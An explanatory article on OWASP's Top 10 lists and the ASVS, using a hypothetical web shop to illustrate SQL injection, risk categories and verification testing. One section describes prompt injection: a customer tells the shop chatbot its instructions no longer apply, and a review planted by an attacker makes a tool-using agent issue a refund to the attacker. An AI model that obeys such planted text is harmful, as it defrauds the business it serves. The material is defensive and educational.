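# OWASP Top 10 lists: from web applications to language models and AI agents

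## What is OWASP, and what are its Top 10 lists?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance and tools for securing software. Its best-known publication is the web Top 10, a list of the ten most critical security risks to web applications. The list first appeared in 2003 and reached its eighth edition in 2025. Since 2023 OWASP has also issued Top 10 lists for software that uses artificial intelligence. The LLM Top 10 covers applications that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Agentic Top 10 covers AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

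OWASP wrote the web Top 10 to teach developers which risks exist. According to *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, a guide from the web security vendor Reflectiz, the list also often serves as a baseline for compliance checks and audits, and it shapes the questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers. People in web security have long argued about how well a list of ten risks suits these uses. The AI lists raise the same question in a field where the risks are newer.

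### Who does the work

OWASP says it launched on 1 December 2001 and became a United States non-profit on 21 April 2004. The W in its name stood for "Web" until 2023. It now has more than 250 local chapters and more than 275 active projects, which volunteers create and maintain. More than 4,000 people volunteer each year, according to OWASP's *Our Mission*.

An OWASP project is a single tool, body of code or document with its own leaders. Under OWASP's *Community Policies*, the foundation must approve each new project, and the leader takes on set duties. *Project Leader Responsibilities*, an older page from the archived OWASP wiki, lists duties that include recruiting contributors, managing the budget and keeping the project neutral between vendors. The web Top 10 is an OWASP project. According to its OWASP page, it has 183 contributors and four leaders: Brian Glas, Neil Smithline, Tanya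 Janca and Torsten Gigler. A different group, the OWASP GenAI Security Project, publishes both AI lists.

OWASP's individual members elect a board that oversees its projects. The first elected board dates from 2011, and three seats were up for election in 2026. OWASP also has a small paid staff. In 2019, its *About The Open Web Application Security Project* listed seven people, including one responsible for finding sponsorships and grants. Sponsors supply money or materials in return for credit. OWASP's archived project rules promised financial sponsors at least a year of credit, by name or logo, on the project's homepage or in the document itself.

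OWASP's rules require the organisation to be vendor-neutral, but some of its volunteers work for security vendors. When OWASP (2025) announced the Agentic Top 10, it quoted Keren Katz, a co-lead of the list who manages AI security at Tenable, and Steve Wilson, the founder of the LLM Top 10 and chief product officer at Exabeam. Both companies sell security products. People from the security industry do much of the writing, though this is no evidence that Katz or Wilson shaped a list to favour a product.

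### One flaw in a web shop

Suppose a web shop has an order-tracking page where a customer types an order number, and the shop's program pastes it into a database command written in the language SQL. The command is roughly `find orders where number = '1042'`. If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the command becomes `find orders where number = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since one always equals one, the database returns every order in the shop, including names and addresses. This attack is called SQL injection. Reflectiz gives the same string as a way to get past a login form. The long-established and dependable remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

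Security specialists have several labels for what is wrong with this page, and it is easy to confuse them.

A kind of mistake is called a *weakness*. MITRE, an American non-profit, catalogues weaknesses in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where SQL injection is number 89. The catalogue reached version 5.0 in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each entry describes a mistake that programmers make in general, rather than one made at a particular shop.

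A *vulnerability* is an instance of the mistake in a particular product. If the shop runs on an e-commerce package that thousands of other shops also use, and a researcher reports the flaw, it will normally get an entry in the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), where every shop using the package can look it up. If the shop's own programmer wrote the page, the flaw will usually have no CVE entry, since nobody else runs the code. The register is therefore a poor guide to how often custom-built websites have a given flaw.

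The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how bad a flaw is with a *severity score* from 0 to 10. The score depends on, among other things, whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much an attack would harm the secrecy, correctness and availability of the data. Under version 3.1, an injection flaw (CWE-89) that lets any visitor read, alter and wipe the whole database scores 9.8, while a flaw of the same type that requires a login and only allows reading scores 6.5.

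A *risk category* is much wider than any of these. The Injection category in the 2025 web Top 10 includes SQL injection, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers, and several less common types. OWASP ranks the category by judging web applications in general, using test data and a survey of practitioners. Injection is fifth in 2025, two places lower than in 2021. The lower rank doesn't make our shop any safer, because anyone who types the string can still attack its order page.

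The ten categories of 2025 are these, with an example of each from the shop.

| Rank | Category | What it could look like in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken Access Control | A customer changes the account number in the web address and sees a stranger's orders |
| 2 | Security Misconfiguration | The administrator's console still accepts the factory password |
| 3 | Software Supply Chain Failures | An attacker has slipped code into a payment library that the shop downloads |
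| 4 | Cryptographic Failures | The shop stores passwords as plain text |
| 5 | Injection | The order-tracking page described above |
| 6 | Insecure Design | Anyone who knows a customer's birthday can reset the password, exactly as the designers planned |
| 7 | Authentication Failures | The login form allows unlimited guesses |
| 8 | Software or Data Integrity Failures | The server installs an update without checking who made it |
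| 9 | Logging & Alerting Failures | Ten thousand logins fail in an hour and nobody gets an alert |
| 10 | Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | An order for minus three lamps produces a refund |

These categories are not always clearly separate. Dominik Holzapfel of the security testing firm NVISO points out in his commentary *OWASP Top 10 2025* that a tester who sees an application only from outside often cannot tell a design flaw from a programming error, and that category 8 partly overlaps with Injection. The categories are also very large. By his count, half of them cover more than 30 weakness types each.

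MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, which follows the draft of the list, places 246 of the 944 weaknesses in MITRE's catalogue, or about a quarter, under the ten categories. These range from broad classes of weakness to specific mistakes. Under Broken Access Control, for instance, MITRE lists both "Improper Access Control", one of the most general entries in the catalogue, and an entry for one wrong setting on one kind of browser cookie. MITRE notes that it will work with OWASP to improve the mapping.

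### Awareness document and verification standard

An *awareness document* describes risks so that people know about them. A *verification standard* is a set of requirements written so that a tester can check whether a system meets each one.

Suppose the shop's owner asks a tester whether the site is free of Insecure Design. The tester can look for bad design decisions and report any they find, but can never be sure of having found them all, and so can't answer yes. If the owner instead asks whether every database query in the program is parameterised, the tester can check each query in the code and answer yes or no. A second tester should reach the same answer.

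OWASP's verification standard is the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), begun in 2008 and now at version 5.0. OWASP's project page for the web Top 10 describes that list as "a standard awareness document". But the page opens by calling it "the reference standard for the most critical web application security risks", and OWASP urges companies there to adopt it. A manager who reads the page quickly might therefore think the Top 10 is a standard that an application can pass.

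Holzapfel takes a stricter view. He reads OWASP's current position as being that the Top 10 is at most a bare minimum for coding rules and penetration tests (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems), and that anyone who wants something testable should use the ASVS. He thinks it is unwise to order or sell a penetration test "according to the Top 10". His advice matches the practice of his firm, NVISO, which bases its application assessments on the ASVS.

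### The shop adds a chatbot, then gives it tools

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to write plausible replies to the text it receives. A *language model application* is ordinary software that uses such a model. Suppose the shop adds a support chatbot, and a customer asks it when the lamp will arrive. The shop's software combines the developer's instructions (be polite, discuss only orders and products, never hand out discount codes), a few pages from the help centre and the customer's question, sends them to the model, and displays the reply.

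*Prompt injection* is input that makes the model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. A customer might tell the chatbot that its earlier instructions no longer apply and ask for a discount code. If the chatbot reads product reviews, an attacker may only need to plant an instruction in one of them. The name recalls SQL injection, in which text that should be data also ends up working as a command. SQL injection can be prevented by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the help pages and the reviews as one run of text, and developers have no equally dependable way to separate them.

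An *agent* is an AI system that plans and acts through tools, often with a memory and delegated permissions. Tenable (2025) adds that agents do this "with limited or no human oversight". The shop's chatbot becomes an agent when the owner lets it look up orders, issue refunds, write to the courier and remember earlier conversations. The planted review, which could previously produce a wrong or embarrassing answer, might now trigger a refund to the attacker's account, which would appear in the shop's records as a payment its own software had permission to make. OWASP's announcement of the Agentic Top 10 highlights such risks, including hijacked behaviour, misused tools and abused privileges.

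### Editions and dates

OWASP's web lists carry their year of publication in the title, but its AI lists tend to carry the coming year. For example, the LLM Top 10 for 2025 came out in November 2024, about a year before the web Top 10 for 2025. OWASP released the Agentic Top 10 on 10 December 2025, and a contributor from Amazon Web Services called it the list for 2026 that same day. The 2026 LLM Top 10 is an exception, because it came out in 2026. OWASP (2026) dates the document 3 August, but the press release from OWASP (2026) followed on 2 September, so some accounts may date the list a month late.

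The 2025 web list came out in two steps. MITRE dates the first release candidate, a public draft, to 6 November 2025. The next day, Underhill (2025) also described it as a draft in *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*. But project leaders Smithline and Janca said the list was final and only the official write-up was in preview, according to a news report that survives as Briefly's *Broken access control still tops list of app sec top 10*. On 13 December, the project page still showed 2021 as the stable edition and 2025 as a release candidate, according to Kapernikov's *Owasptop10 2025* (2025).

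Late December 2025 is the safest date for the change, and the best evidence for it is in the project's files. On 24 December 2025 the maintainers of OWASP's document repository redirected its front page to the 2025 edition, which the repository now marks "Final". The exact day could be slightly off, since a redirect is not an announcement. Reflectiz says the list was "confirmed in January 2026", but its guide is unreliable on other details. For example, it says the 2021 category for server-side request forgery (tricking a server into fetching an address of the attacker's choosing) went into Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions. It actually went into Broken Access Control, as NVISO reports.

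| Published | Document |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Web Top 10, first edition |
| 2004 | Web Top 10, 2004 edition |
| 2007 | Web Top 10, 2007 edition |
| 2008 | ASVS, first drafts |
| 2010 | Web Top 10, 2010 edition |
| 2013 | Web Top 10, 2013 edition |
| 2017 | Web Top 10, 2017 edition |
| 2021 | Web Top 10, 2021 edition |
| 2023 | LLM Top 10, first edition |
| November 2024 | LLM Top 10, "2025" edition |
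| May 2025 | ASVS, version 5.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | Web Top 10, 2025 edition, release candidate |
| 10 December 2025 | Agentic Top 10, first edition |
| About 24 December 2025 | Web Top 10, 2025 edition, final |
| 3 August 2026 | LLM Top 10, "2026" edition |

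## How did a list meant to raise awareness become a testing standard?

The first web Top 10 grew out of an email forum on web application security, where members were discussing in early December 2002 which problems to include. Steven Christey of MITRE, who edited the CVE register, offered statistics from it showing that cross-site scripting was the second most frequently reported flaw of the year, while SQL injection was fairly rare. Jeff Williams, who ran the web security company Aspect Security, didn't want to rely on public data because it misses many serious flaws in custom code (Williams, 2002). He thought the best list would come from people who had spent the past few years working with web applications. He posted eighteen candidates and said the group would have to cut some.

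OWASP announced the finished list six weeks later, on 13 January 2003. Aspect Security sponsored the report and Williams co-wrote it, according to ESJ's *Top Ten Web Application Weak Spots* (2003). In a statement published by Contrast Security (2017), Williams said the first edition "was just anecdotal" and that the project had since become more scientific.

From the start, the people behind the list wanted it to do more than raise awareness, and readers who later treated it as a standard were doing what OWASP had once asked. Williams called it a "call to arms" in CRN's *Group Names Top Web Application Flaws*, and added that government and business should demand applications without these flaws. In the press release, which Williams (2003) posted to the forum, Christey said that buyers could now hold vendors to "a minimum set of expectations". The next edition, OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004),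 called the list "a powerful awareness document" on its front page, but in the introduction OWASP (2004) invited organisations to join the companies that had adopted it "as a minimum standard".

The list's format also encouraged people to use it as a testing standard. OWASP copied the layout of a successful list of network security holes published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the FBI. That list named flaws in specific, widely used products, so an administrator could check whether the company's copy of a product had them. OWASP explained in 2004 that it couldn't do the same because every website is different, so it had organised its list by category. The list still looked like a checklist, but its categories were much harder to test for than flaws in a named product.

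### Who adopted it

The 2004 edition includes a list of adopters. By OWASP's account, the US Federal Trade Commission strongly recommended that all companies use the Top 10 and make sure their partners did too. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides IT to the US military, counted it among the best practices for the military's security certification process. The adopters also include British Telecom, IBM Global Services, Sun Microsystems and two universities that taught the Top 10. OWASP was asking users to write in, so the adopter list is better evidence of the Top 10's popularity than of how organizations used it.

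The payment card industry went furthest. Its Data Security Standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that process or store card data, including our web shop. Version 1.1, in 2006, required developers to follow secure coding guidelines such as OWASP's and listed ten kinds of flaw to prevent, which matched the 2004 Top 10 item for item. Version 1.2, in 2008, switched to the 2007 list and added that if OWASP updated its guide, companies had to use the new version. This meant that a group of volunteers could change what shops had to do to take cards. The wording was slightly confusing because it cited the OWASP Guide, a much longer manual, while the ten items came from the Top 10.

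The link weakened later. From version 2.0 in 2010 to version 3.2.1 in 2018, the standard mentioned the OWASP Guide only as one example of good practice, alongside material from SANS and CERT. In the current version, 4.0.1, the corresponding requirement (6.2.4) doesn't name OWASP and lists broad kinds of attack that developers must guard against, such as attacks on access control and business logic.

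In its early years, though, people in the card industry used the name as shorthand. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Summary of Changes from PABP v1.4* (2007), which concerns a sister standard for payment software, refers to one requirement as "OWASP". The card rules also created a market for security products. OWASP's page of adopters said that merchants had to get a security review of all their custom code. But by October 2008, they could instead use a web application firewall, which filters requests before they reach the site, according to the council's *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008). Stephen Gates of Zenedge, a security vendor, told TechBeacon in 2017 that such firewalls often have the Top 10 "already built into" them.

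A white paper from the training company Security Innovation gives a plausible reason why the Top 10 was chosen over other documents. Many regulations and industry standards set high-level requirements and give little detail about specific defences, whereas the Top 10 materials describe particular flaws and how to prevent them. Regulators could save themselves a lot of work by referring to them. Toolmakers and trainers had similar reasons. Synopsys, which sold code-testing tools, describes the list as a checklist and internal development standard for many of the world's largest organisations. Gisela Hinojosa, a consultant at the testing company Cobalt, calls it "the standard we use to train pentesters" in *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025).

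### What OWASP said about it

By the third edition, the people writing the list were worried. In *OWASP Top 10 2007 Update RC1*, an exchange with the edition's lead author, Andrew van der Stock, von Stuppe (2007) complained that many developers already saw the list as the de facto standard for everything in web application security. Van der Stock agreed that people really needed ten things to do right, but said the Top 10 was a particular type of document and couldn't change very much.

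He put a warning at the front instead. In Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You’re Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), he recalled it as "This is not a standard; please don't use it as such." The printed text is slightly softer. OWASP (2007) called the document "first and foremost an education piece, not a standard", and asked readers not to adopt it as a policy or standard without talking to OWASP first. Yet compliance influenced the contents of that same edition. OWASP included two cryptography categories that would not have made the list on MITRE's raw data, partly because these flaws caused trouble with compliance with PCI DSS, the card industry standard that had borrowed OWASP's list.

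Ten years later, in the 2017 edition, OWASP instead accepted that the list had become "the de facto application security standard" and said it had written the recommendations "in a testable way" to help companies adopt them. It pointed readers who needed "a true standard" to the ASVS, but thought the Top 10 was a great start for most.

The 2021 edition has the most detailed advice. On a page about using the Top 10 as a standard, OWASP concedes that organisations have done so since 2003, and tells those who still want to that the list is "the bare minimum and just a starting point". The page compares the list with the ASVS use by use:

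| Use | Top 10 | ASVS |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes | (left blank) |
| Training | Entry level | Comprehensive |
| Coding standard, code review, peer review checklist, penetration testing, tool support | Bare minimum | Yes |
| Design and architecture, unit testing, integration testing, supply chain security | Occasionally | Yes |

The introduction to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) has no such table, but its account of the method acknowledges that testers may never be able to test some important risks reliably. On a separate site about how the list is built, OWASP (2025) says that the list has "grown into a pseudo standard" for compliance, education and vendor tools.

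### Why a risk category is not a test

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a site with "no Injection", not just parameterised queries. The category covers 38 types of weakness. Finding one proves that the shop has a problem, but finding none shows only that the inputs tested did no harm where they were entered. The category doesn't specify which inputs and places are enough to test, so two competent testers can stop at different points and both report a clean result.

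This is tolerable for Injection because a successful attack is easy to recognise. The database returns rows it shouldn't, or a script runs in the browser. Some other categories have no comparable sign for a tool to look for.

Insecure Design is the clearest case. Take the shop's password reset, which relies on the customer's birthday.

- A code scanner reads the program without running it. It can confirm that the reset function compares two dates and contains no familiar programming mistake. It has no way of knowing that a birthday makes a poor secret.
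- A dynamic scanner sends requests to the running site and examines the responses. It may notice that the form allows unlimited guesses. Otherwise the page works as intended: a correct date gets a reset and a wrong one gets an error.
- A penetration tester will probably spot the problem, because people know that birthdays are easy to find out. But she can't rule out others.

OWASP places Insecure Design "beyond the scope of most forms of testing". Holzapfel of NVISO adds that a penetration test comes too late for this category, since the company made its design decisions before anyone wrote the code. He recommends threat modelling, in which developers and security staff work through possible attacks before anyone builds the system.

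Logging also fails as a test, but because much of the evidence lies outside the program. Suppose ten thousand logins fail in an hour. A code scanner can find places where the program writes nothing to a log, but OWASP notes that it may be unable to detect whether the parts that matter are recording serious breaches. A dynamic scanner can produce the ten thousand failures, but it receives only the site's replies, not the log on the server. A penetration tester may learn that the attack set off an alarm in the test environment, but companies rarely monitor that environment as they do the live site. None of these methods can show whether somebody at the shop will read the alert on a Sunday night. OWASP says an assessor has to find that out by interviewing staff and reviewing a sample of how they handled real incidents.

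Even the more technical categories have gaps of this kind. In the 2007 edition, OWASP went through them tool by tool. For pages that only some users should reach, it explained that scanners had trouble guessing hidden addresses and couldn't determine which users should see which page, while code analysis struggled to recognise access rules that programmers had written themselves. It is still difficult to establish who should see what, and Holzapfel says an external tester needs documentation and interviews to test access control properly. He regards just three of the ten 2025 categories as highly relevant to an ordinary penetration test: Broken Access Control, Injection and Authentication Failures.

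MITRE takes the same view of what a category can describe. Its weakness catalogue entry *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* prohibits analysts from labelling a real vulnerability with the Insecure Design category.

No tool can honestly claim full coverage of the Top 10, because at least two of its categories are untestable. A vendor could write a single check for each category and advertise a tool that addresses all ten, but those checks would cover only about 4% of the 248 weakness types OWASP counts in the 2025 categories. In the 2021 edition, OWASP discourages any claim of full coverage "because it's simply untrue" and calls the ASVS the only acceptable choice for tool vendors.

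### The case against top ten lists, and for them

Some critics object to the whole format, most famously the software security specialist Gary McGraw. Soon after SANS and MITRE published a list of 25 dangerous programming errors, McGraw (2009) responded with eleven objections in *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don’t Work*. Several rest on the point that a general list is not tailored to any particular organisation. A company's most damaging flaws depend on its technology, its programmers' habits and its business, and McGraw says a company would be very lucky if its own list matched a generic one. He supports lists that an organisation draws up from its own defects, which he has found very powerful.

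He also thinks that such lists help auditors more than developers. There are endless ways to write insecure code, so he would rather teach people the right way than show them mistakes. Lists also go out of date. Williams's advice to ESJ in 2003 included storing passwords with SHA-1, a scrambling function that specialists no longer recommend for passwords.

McGraw also complains that lists concentrate on bugs in the code, although about half of all security defects are flaws in the design. OWASP eventually addressed this by adding the category Insecure Design in 2021. The change made the list a better description of what goes wrong with software, but it also made the list harder to use as a test. If OWASP took all of its critics' advice, auditors could hardly use the result.

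McGraw's warning about metrics is the one that matters most to a company that measures itself against the list. Suppose that in 2016 the shop has one known flaw, a cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a logged-in customer's browser place an order the customer never wanted. CSRF is on the 2013 list, so the shop reports that it is clean on nine of the ten categories. In 2017 OWASP drops CSRF from the list. If the shop is also clean on the new entries, its score rises to ten out of ten even though it hasn't fixed the flaw.

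OWASP has long told readers not to stop at ten. Silent Signal's *OWASP Top 10 is overrated* (2014) argues that they stop there anyway, because checking the items on a list is easier than thinking a problem through. Van der Stock similarly told Pivot Point Security (2020) that the list is so approachable that people think it is all they need to do. He said it has only "theoretically" ten things in it and put the real number at 43.

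The defenders mostly accept these points but argue that the alternative was worse. An application can have hundreds of potential vulnerabilities, and few companies in 2003 knew where to begin. John Steven of Synopsys told TechBeacon that the Top 10 was "a massive innovation" because it turned a baffling list of problems into one that businesses of all sizes could tackle. Even McGraw concedes that top ten lists get software people thinking about attackers, and that almost any attention to the subject is good.

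The other defence is that the list made companies spend money on security. Chris Eng, who had worked in the field since before the list existed, argues in *OWASP Top 10 Update* (2017) that inclusion in PCI DSS gave the list an importance it could never have gained on its own. Many companies suddenly had to invest in preventing the flaws it named, "and they did". He also argues that a company with thousands of applications needs some common baseline, even a crude one. Eng gives no figures, and his employer, Veracode, sells application testing and benefited from the spending. But his claim is easy to believe, because companies could more easily have left an optional awareness document out of their budgets.

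### Did it reduce flaws?

There is little evidence on whether spending more on security has led to fewer flaws. Around 2013, the security consultancy HALOCK saw "very little direct evidence" that web applications had become more secure since the 2010 edition. It noted that Verizon's annual report on data breaches showed a shift from hacking and malware to trickery and physical access, and asked whether secure coding was the reason. The breach figures aren't enough to tell, because attackers may change their methods for many reasons.

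Eng was pessimistic about results, though not about budgets. The draft of the 2017 list left the top vulnerabilities unchanged, and he took this to mean that the same flaws, often easy to fix, were still affecting software. Williams, who disagreed with Eng about that draft, also thought that "all the focus on hygiene hasn't worked". But an unchanged ranking is weak evidence of failure, because the order would have stayed the same even if every type of flaw had become half as common since 2013.

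CSRF is the most encouraging example. OWASP wanted developers to start protecting their applications against it straight away, so it ranked the flaw fifth in 2007, although it was only 36th in MITRE's data. OWASP removed CSRF from the list in 2017 after finding it in only 5% of applications, and noted that many frameworks (ready-made code on which programmers build websites) now included defences against it. The list may have helped by making the flaw famous, but the framework developers might have acted anyway, and there is no comparable figure for 2007.

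In the 2025 edition, OWASP says standardised frameworks appear to be reducing authentication failures. Holzapfel says that with modern frameworks, a developer almost has to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection or cross-site scripting. If they are right, much of the improvement came from tools that made the safe way the default, even for programmers who may never have read the Top 10.

A researcher measuring the list's effect would need to follow similar applications over time and compare companies that used the list with companies that didn't. Neither Eng nor HALOCK makes this comparison, and it would be hard to make with OWASP's data, because the scope grew from about 30 weakness types in 2017 to almost 400 in 2021 and 589 in 2025.

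## What does the Application Security Verification Standard do that a Top 10 cannot?

OWASP began writing the ASVS in 2008, a year after van der Stock warned readers that the Top 10 was not a standard. The ASVS was OWASP's first standard, according to Dark Reading's *New Open Standard Arrives For Gauging Security of Web Apps, Services*. Mike Boberski, a security consultant, led the project. In the alpha draft, OWASP (2008) said the main aim was to "normalize the range in the coverage and level of rigor" of the security testing on the market. One company that bought a security test might get an afternoon with a scanner while another got weeks of expert work, and a buyer with no technical background had little chance of telling the two apart.

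The draft was meant to help developers judge how far to trust an application, show makers of security components what to build, and give buyers requirements to write into contracts.

### The four levels of 2008

The drafts sorted tests mainly by how the tester worked. Each level required more than the one below, and the choice of level depended on what an attack could damage.

| Level | What the tester had to do | Typical application |
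|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated | Run one tool against the live site (1A) and another over the source code (1B), then check the findings by hand | Minimum risk |
| 2. Manual | Attack the site by hand (2A) and read the source code (2B) | Card payments, personal data |
| 3. Design | Do all of Level 2, then model the likely attacks and check that the defences work everywhere the application needs them | Healthcare data, business-critical functions |
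| 4. Internal | Do all of Level 3, then search the whole code base for malicious code that a developer might have planted | Life and safety, critical infrastructure, defence |

The right-hand column follows the second draft, the beta. The alpha put transactions up to $100,000 at Level 2, and transactions up to $1,000,000 and card payments at Level 3. In the beta, OWASP (2008) removed the dollar limits and moved card payments to Level 2, which would have meant much less work for our web shop.

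A raw scanner report was not enough to meet Level 1, the lowest level. The tester had to confirm every scanner result by hand, either by trying the attack or by reading the code, because unverified results did not "provide any assurance". Scanners mostly look for signatures, which are patterns that tend to accompany a flaw. Harmless code can match a signature too, so a raw report may be full of false alarms.

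The rule only dealt with false alarms, though, because checking a scanner's findings doesn't reveal what it missed. OWASP accepted this at Level 1. The beta's guidance was that "if an application passes the signatures, then it passes", as long as the tester's report explained what the signatures did.

At Level 2, the tester needed positive evidence that a defence worked, such as code that parameterises every database query. A clean scan no longer counted as a pass.

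From Level 2 upwards, the drafts also required the report to give specific evidence that each pass was complete and correct. For each fail, it had to give the location, steps to reproduce it and a risk rating. The evidence for passes helped buyers, because a report that lists only flaws doesn't show what else the tester checked.

### Did misuse of the Top 10 lead to the ASVS?

According to Pivot Point Security's *OWASP ASVS Testing Guide*, OWASP released the standard "to address the piece that was missing from the Top 10", namely a way to match controls to risk. There is little evidence from the time that OWASP wrote the ASVS because it saw companies misusing the Top 10.

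The introductions to both drafts give the uneven market as the reason for the standard and don't mention the Top 10. The alpha mentions the list only among some useful links and in its glossary, where the definition is still blank. When the standard came out, Boberski complained about how people tested rather than which document they tested against. He told Dark Reading that the standard would help "differentiate between folks running tools and folks doing detailed design-based analysis".

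The better argument for a link is that the two documents shared authors. Williams, who co-wrote the first Top 10, reviewed the alpha, and he and Dave Wichers, also of Aspect Security, became co-authors of the beta. Van der Stock contributed to the 2009 version and was a lead author of version 2, according to OWASP's archived project page. Their knowledge of how companies used the Top 10 probably influenced them, but neither the drafts nor Boberski's account gives it as a motive.

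The two explanations are compatible. A cheap scan sold as a "Top 10 test" would have been an example of the uneven market that Boberski wanted to fix. Later editions of the Top 10 point readers to the ASVS. Pivot Point Security (2019) noted that Level 1 of ASVS 4.0 focused more on the Top 10's flaws than before.

### From the drafts to version 5.0

OWASP finished the first version in 2009. Version 2.0 followed in 2014, 3.0 in 2015 and 4.0 in 2019. According to the current project page, OWASP released 5.0 at its Barcelona conference on 30 May 2025. Over these years the number of levels fell from four to three, but the change in their meaning matters more.

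One edition from before 4.0, preserved in OWASP's *v4 Access control verification requirements*, had 19 chapters and three levels called Opportunistic, Standard and Advanced, names that no longer described the tester's method. In 4.0, OWASP removed Level 0, which had covered tool scans and basic penetration tests.

OWASP's *ASVS requirements* counts 286 requirements in version 4.0.3 of the standard, from 2021. Others count 278 or about 260, perhaps because they leave out withdrawn entries. According to OWASP's *ASVS process*, a penetration tester could check everything at Level 1, most applications should aim for Level 2, and Level 3 was for the most critical systems.

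SoftwareMill, a software company that uses the standard, explains in *What's New in ASVS 5.0* that Level 1 was large because OWASP wanted requirements that an outsider could test. Level 1 had 131 requirements, although it was supposed to be the bare minimum, while Level 3 added only about 20 to Level 2. The preface to version 4.0 warned that testing from outside kept missing critical problems, so a company that relied on such testing could do a lot of work to reach Level 1 and still miss them.

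For version 5.0, the maintainers decided to base the levels on "risk rather than testability", according to OWASP's *Roadmap to version 5.0*. They moved many requirements from Level 1 to Level 2.

| | 2008 drafts | Version 4.0.3 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Chapters of requirements | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Requirements | (varied between drafts) | 286 | About 350 |
| At Level 1 | (varied) | 131 | About 70 |
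| Added at Level 3 | (varied) | About 20 | About 90 |
| What Level 1 means | Tools do the testing and a person checks their findings | An outsider can test everything | The first defences to put in place |

The total for 5.0 comes from Intertek's *OWASP Release Version 5.0 of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*. The Level 1 figure is an estimate from arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, which puts about 20% of the requirements at that level. Level 2 now covers less common or more complicated attacks and suits most business applications, while Level 3 is for organizations such as banks and hospitals. The standard is now much easier to start using, though it is longer than ever.

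In version 5.0, OWASP also dropped the requirements about architecture to concentrate on the properties of the finished product, according to Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*. Companies must instead write down their security decisions. For the shop's login form, which allows unlimited guesses, requirement 6.1.1 calls for a document that defines how the shop limits guessing, and 6.3.1 requires the form to follow that document. OWASP's *Introducing the 5.0 release of the ASVS* (2025) presents this as flexibility for organisations with different needs. But a shop might document a foolish limit, such as a thousand guesses a minute, and the tester would then have to judge whether that counts as a defence.

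OWASP removed some requirements because it had come to think them wrong or impractical. One required developers to wipe sensitive data from memory after use, which is impossible in most cases. OWASP also lowered the minimum password length from 12 characters to 8, with 15 strongly recommended, and SoftwareMill saw more argument about this than about any other change. A shop that accepts ten-character passwords would have failed that requirement in 2021 and passes it now, so the standard's answers, though definite, are only as good as current expert opinion.

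### From Broken Access Control to a pass or a fail

Chapter 8 of ASVS 5.0, "Authorization", contains most of the requirements that match Broken Access Control, the category that covers a customer seeing a stranger's orders. Four of the chapter's 13 requirements are at Level 1. The table paraphrases six requirements from the copy of the standard in Glama's *asvs_official.json* and adds what a tester might find in the shop.

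| Requirement | Level | What must be true | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1.1 | 1 | Written rules define who may use which functions and data | A document says that customers see only their own orders and support staff see all of them | The rules exist only in the programmer's head |
| 8.2.1 | 1 | Only people with explicit permission can use a function | A customer who types in the address of the refund page gets a refusal | The refund page has no link, but it works for anyone who finds it |
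| 8.2.2 | 1 | Only people with explicit permission can reach a particular item | Ben asks for Anna's order and gets a refusal | Ben sees Anna's order |
| 8.2.3 | 2 | The same holds for single fields | Ben can change his delivery address but not the price | Ben adds a price to his request and buys a lamp for a cent |
| 8.3.1 | 1 | The server enforces the rules, not the customer's browser | The server checks each request again | The page hides the refund button, but the server still accepts the request |
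| 8.3.3 | 3 | The original user's permissions decide, not those of a program in between | The invoice system checks whether Ben may see the invoice | The invoice system trusts any request from the shop's own software |

To check 8.2.2, a tester might open two accounts, Anna's and Ben's, and place an order as Anna. She then logs in as Ben and requests Anna's order by number. The shop refuses, but that isn't enough for a pass, because an order can be reachable in several ways. So she also tries to change it, cancel it and download its invoice. Finally, she searches the source code for every place where the program fetches an order, and checks that each one compares the order's owner with the logged-in user.

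If the invoice download skips the comparison, the verdict is a fail. The report gives the address of the download page and the steps for fetching Anna's invoice from Ben's account, so the developer knows what to repair and another tester can repeat the steps afterwards. If every place makes the comparison, the verdict is a pass, and the report can list the places as evidence, which gives the owner far more information than a heading of "Broken Access Control: none found".

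The tester can do this only because ASVS requirement 8.1.1 calls for a document that sets out who is allowed to see what. Holzapfel objected to testing access control from outside because an outsider doesn't know those rules. Under the ASVS, a shop without the document fails before the tester tries any order numbers.

A pass still depends on the tester's care, since she could overlook one of the places in the code. Some requirements are also open to interpretation. Under requirement 8.4.2, administrators' pages must have "multiple layers of security", and although the requirement names several, two testers could disagree about whether a shop has done enough. Chapter 8 also doesn't cover the whole Top 10 category of Broken Access Control. OWASP moved server-side request forgery into that category in 2025, but the standard covers it under requirement 1.3.6, in the chapter on encoding and sanitising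 data. A tester can honestly say that a shop that passes all of chapter 8 has met 13 requirements, but not that it is free of Broken Access Control.

The requirement in 8.2.2 has been in the standard from the start. It was V2.10 in the alpha, V4.11 in the beta and 4.2.1 in version 4.0.3. The 4.0.3 wording appears in Cornucopia's *Operation Level Access Control*. Because the numbers change between versions, OWASP asks people to cite the version too, as in "v5.0.0-8.2.2".

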